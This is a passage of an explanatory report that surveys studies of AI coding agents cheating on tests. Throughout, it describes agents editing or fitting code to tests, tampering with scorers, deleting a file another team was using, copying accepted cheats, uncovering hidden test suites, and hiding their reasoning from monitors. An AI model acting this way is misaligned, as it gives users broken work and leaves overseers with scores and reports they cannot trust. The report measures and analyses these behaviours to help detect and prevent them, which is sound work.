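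In the standard set-up behind the headline rates, an agent that correctly reported a faulty test still had to carry on, and kept receiving the message that its work had failed. When the agents could end the task by asking for a person (last column), the two OpenAI models did so most of the time. Much of their cheating therefore came from a set-up with no honest way to finish. According to Zhong and colleagues, the option reduced success on ordinary tasks relatively little. Repeated feedback had a smaller effect on cheating. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average success rate on the unaltered bug-fixing tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

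Other studies also found that instructions help unevenly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges that required breaking into a system to find hidden text. The strictest prompt lowered the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but raised it for four of the models. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test infrastructure. Rogero reproduces a 2025 result from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model cheated in 80% of runs with or without an instruction not to.

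### Cheating rates in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers current models, in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

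Gray Swan's measure covers more than exploiting tests. According to Faisal, an agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using. That is bad behaviour, but it didn't involve a code test. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and neither Gray Swan's overview page nor Faisal gives the number of coding tasks, so readers can't get a rate for cheating on code tests from the tracker.

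Small differences between models mean little here. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Comparing GPT-5's 76% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% also doesn't show how far OpenAI's models have improved, because the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, unlike Gray Swan's, could not be completed honestly.

Rates this low may also depend on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% then cheated, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". A team of agents that keeps failed submissions in a shared record may therefore spread the cheating that its tests caught.

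### Hidden tests and what they cost

Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, but it also lowered success on the original tasks because agents couldn't use the tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from cheating by editing the tests, but agents could still fit their code to the tests.

*SpecBench* has 30 tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system. The agent can run visible tests that check individual features, while hidden tests use the same features together, as a real user would. All the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but often much lower on the hidden ones. Across all runs, the gap between the two scores grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a modest part of the variation.

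Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which overstates the amount of cheating. They found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. More often, the features worked separately but failed in combination, which can also happen when an honest programmer runs out of time. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which lack of skill would explain at least as well as cheating. Whatever the cause, the hidden tests are useful to someone who needs the program to work.

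Showing the agents more tests helped less reliably. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for a database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

Someone also has to write the hidden tests, and *SpecBench* has an average of 93 per task, compared with 59 visible ones. Hidden tests can also reject correct code. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, found that agents often edited the same test files that the hidden tests had to change. The hidden tests then couldn't be installed, so a correct patch could count as a failure. These conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. The researchers fixed the problem by restoring the files before scoring.

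A possible alternative is to use a model as a judge. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that such a judge detected clear cases of cheating on LiveCodeBench puzzles very well, and that hidden tests added little. This may not hold for larger programs. The judges in *ImpossibleBench* caught 86–89% of cheating on puzzles but only 42–65% on bug-fixing tasks, where some accepted an agent's plausible excuse. Using a judge during training carries a further risk. Rogero describes evidence that penalising models for what a monitor finds in their written reasoning can teach them to hide that reasoning and keep cheating.

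Test writers can also prepare checks that no agent has seen. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, uses several layers of defence. One rebuilds the checks from the specification at scoring time, so answers fitted to the visible tests no longer match. Agents still submitted 132 attempts to bypass the scoring, but none earned a reward. This is a strong result, although it covers only the bypasses that the audit recognised.

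Training a separate model to write the tests, as Code-A1 does, has brought only a small measured benefit so far.

Hidden tests also work only if the model can't see them. According to Rogero, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. He also cites a review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, conducted by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. A copied solution will usually pass hidden tests too. It might satisfy a user, but it makes the model's score misleading.

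### Cheating on security tests

None of these rates measures security. The faulty temperature function returns wrong answers but gives an attacker nothing to exploit, and an agent that never cheats can still write code with an SQL injection flaw that functional tests miss. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) studied 1,030 repair attempts by seven agent systems built on GPT-4o mini. Some repairs passed the functional checks but left out a necessary safeguard, added an incomplete one or introduced a new flaw. These oversights don't show that the model was trying to exploit the tests.

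Cheating would affect security more directly if an agent could see the security tests, because it could block only the input that a test uses and leave the program vulnerable to other inputs. Models have done something similar with static analysers, removing the warning without making the program safer. But no published study appears to have measured how often models pass a security test while leaving the vulnerability in place.

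Le, Shi and Xing come closest to measuring this. They gave agents 112 known bugs to repair from 84 open-source projects, most of them with security consequences. After each repair, they ran a known exploit and then hidden tests that the project's maintainers had written for the real fix. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the exploit in 90.2% of cases but passed the hidden tests in only 60.7%. Of the patches that stopped the exploit, 32.7% failed the hidden tests. The agent hadn't seen the exploit, so it can't simply have tailored its patch to that exploit.

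In another experiment, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, tried to repair 62 bugs in the Go language with and without the exploit's source code. When the model saw the exploit, 59 patches stopped it, up from 43, but the number that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. Some of the extra patches may have been fitted to the exploit. The numbers are small, though, and each condition had only one run.

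A patch that fails the maintainers' hidden tests may still be secure. For example, one bug crashed PHP's `range()` function when it received a number and a list. A patch that rejects every pair of inputs of different types may well remove the vulnerability, but it fails the hidden test because it also rejects a number paired with a numeric string, which PHP is supposed to accept. Researchers would have to attack the same weakness in new ways to distinguish such patches from ones that block only the known exploit. Le, Shi and Xing did not do this.
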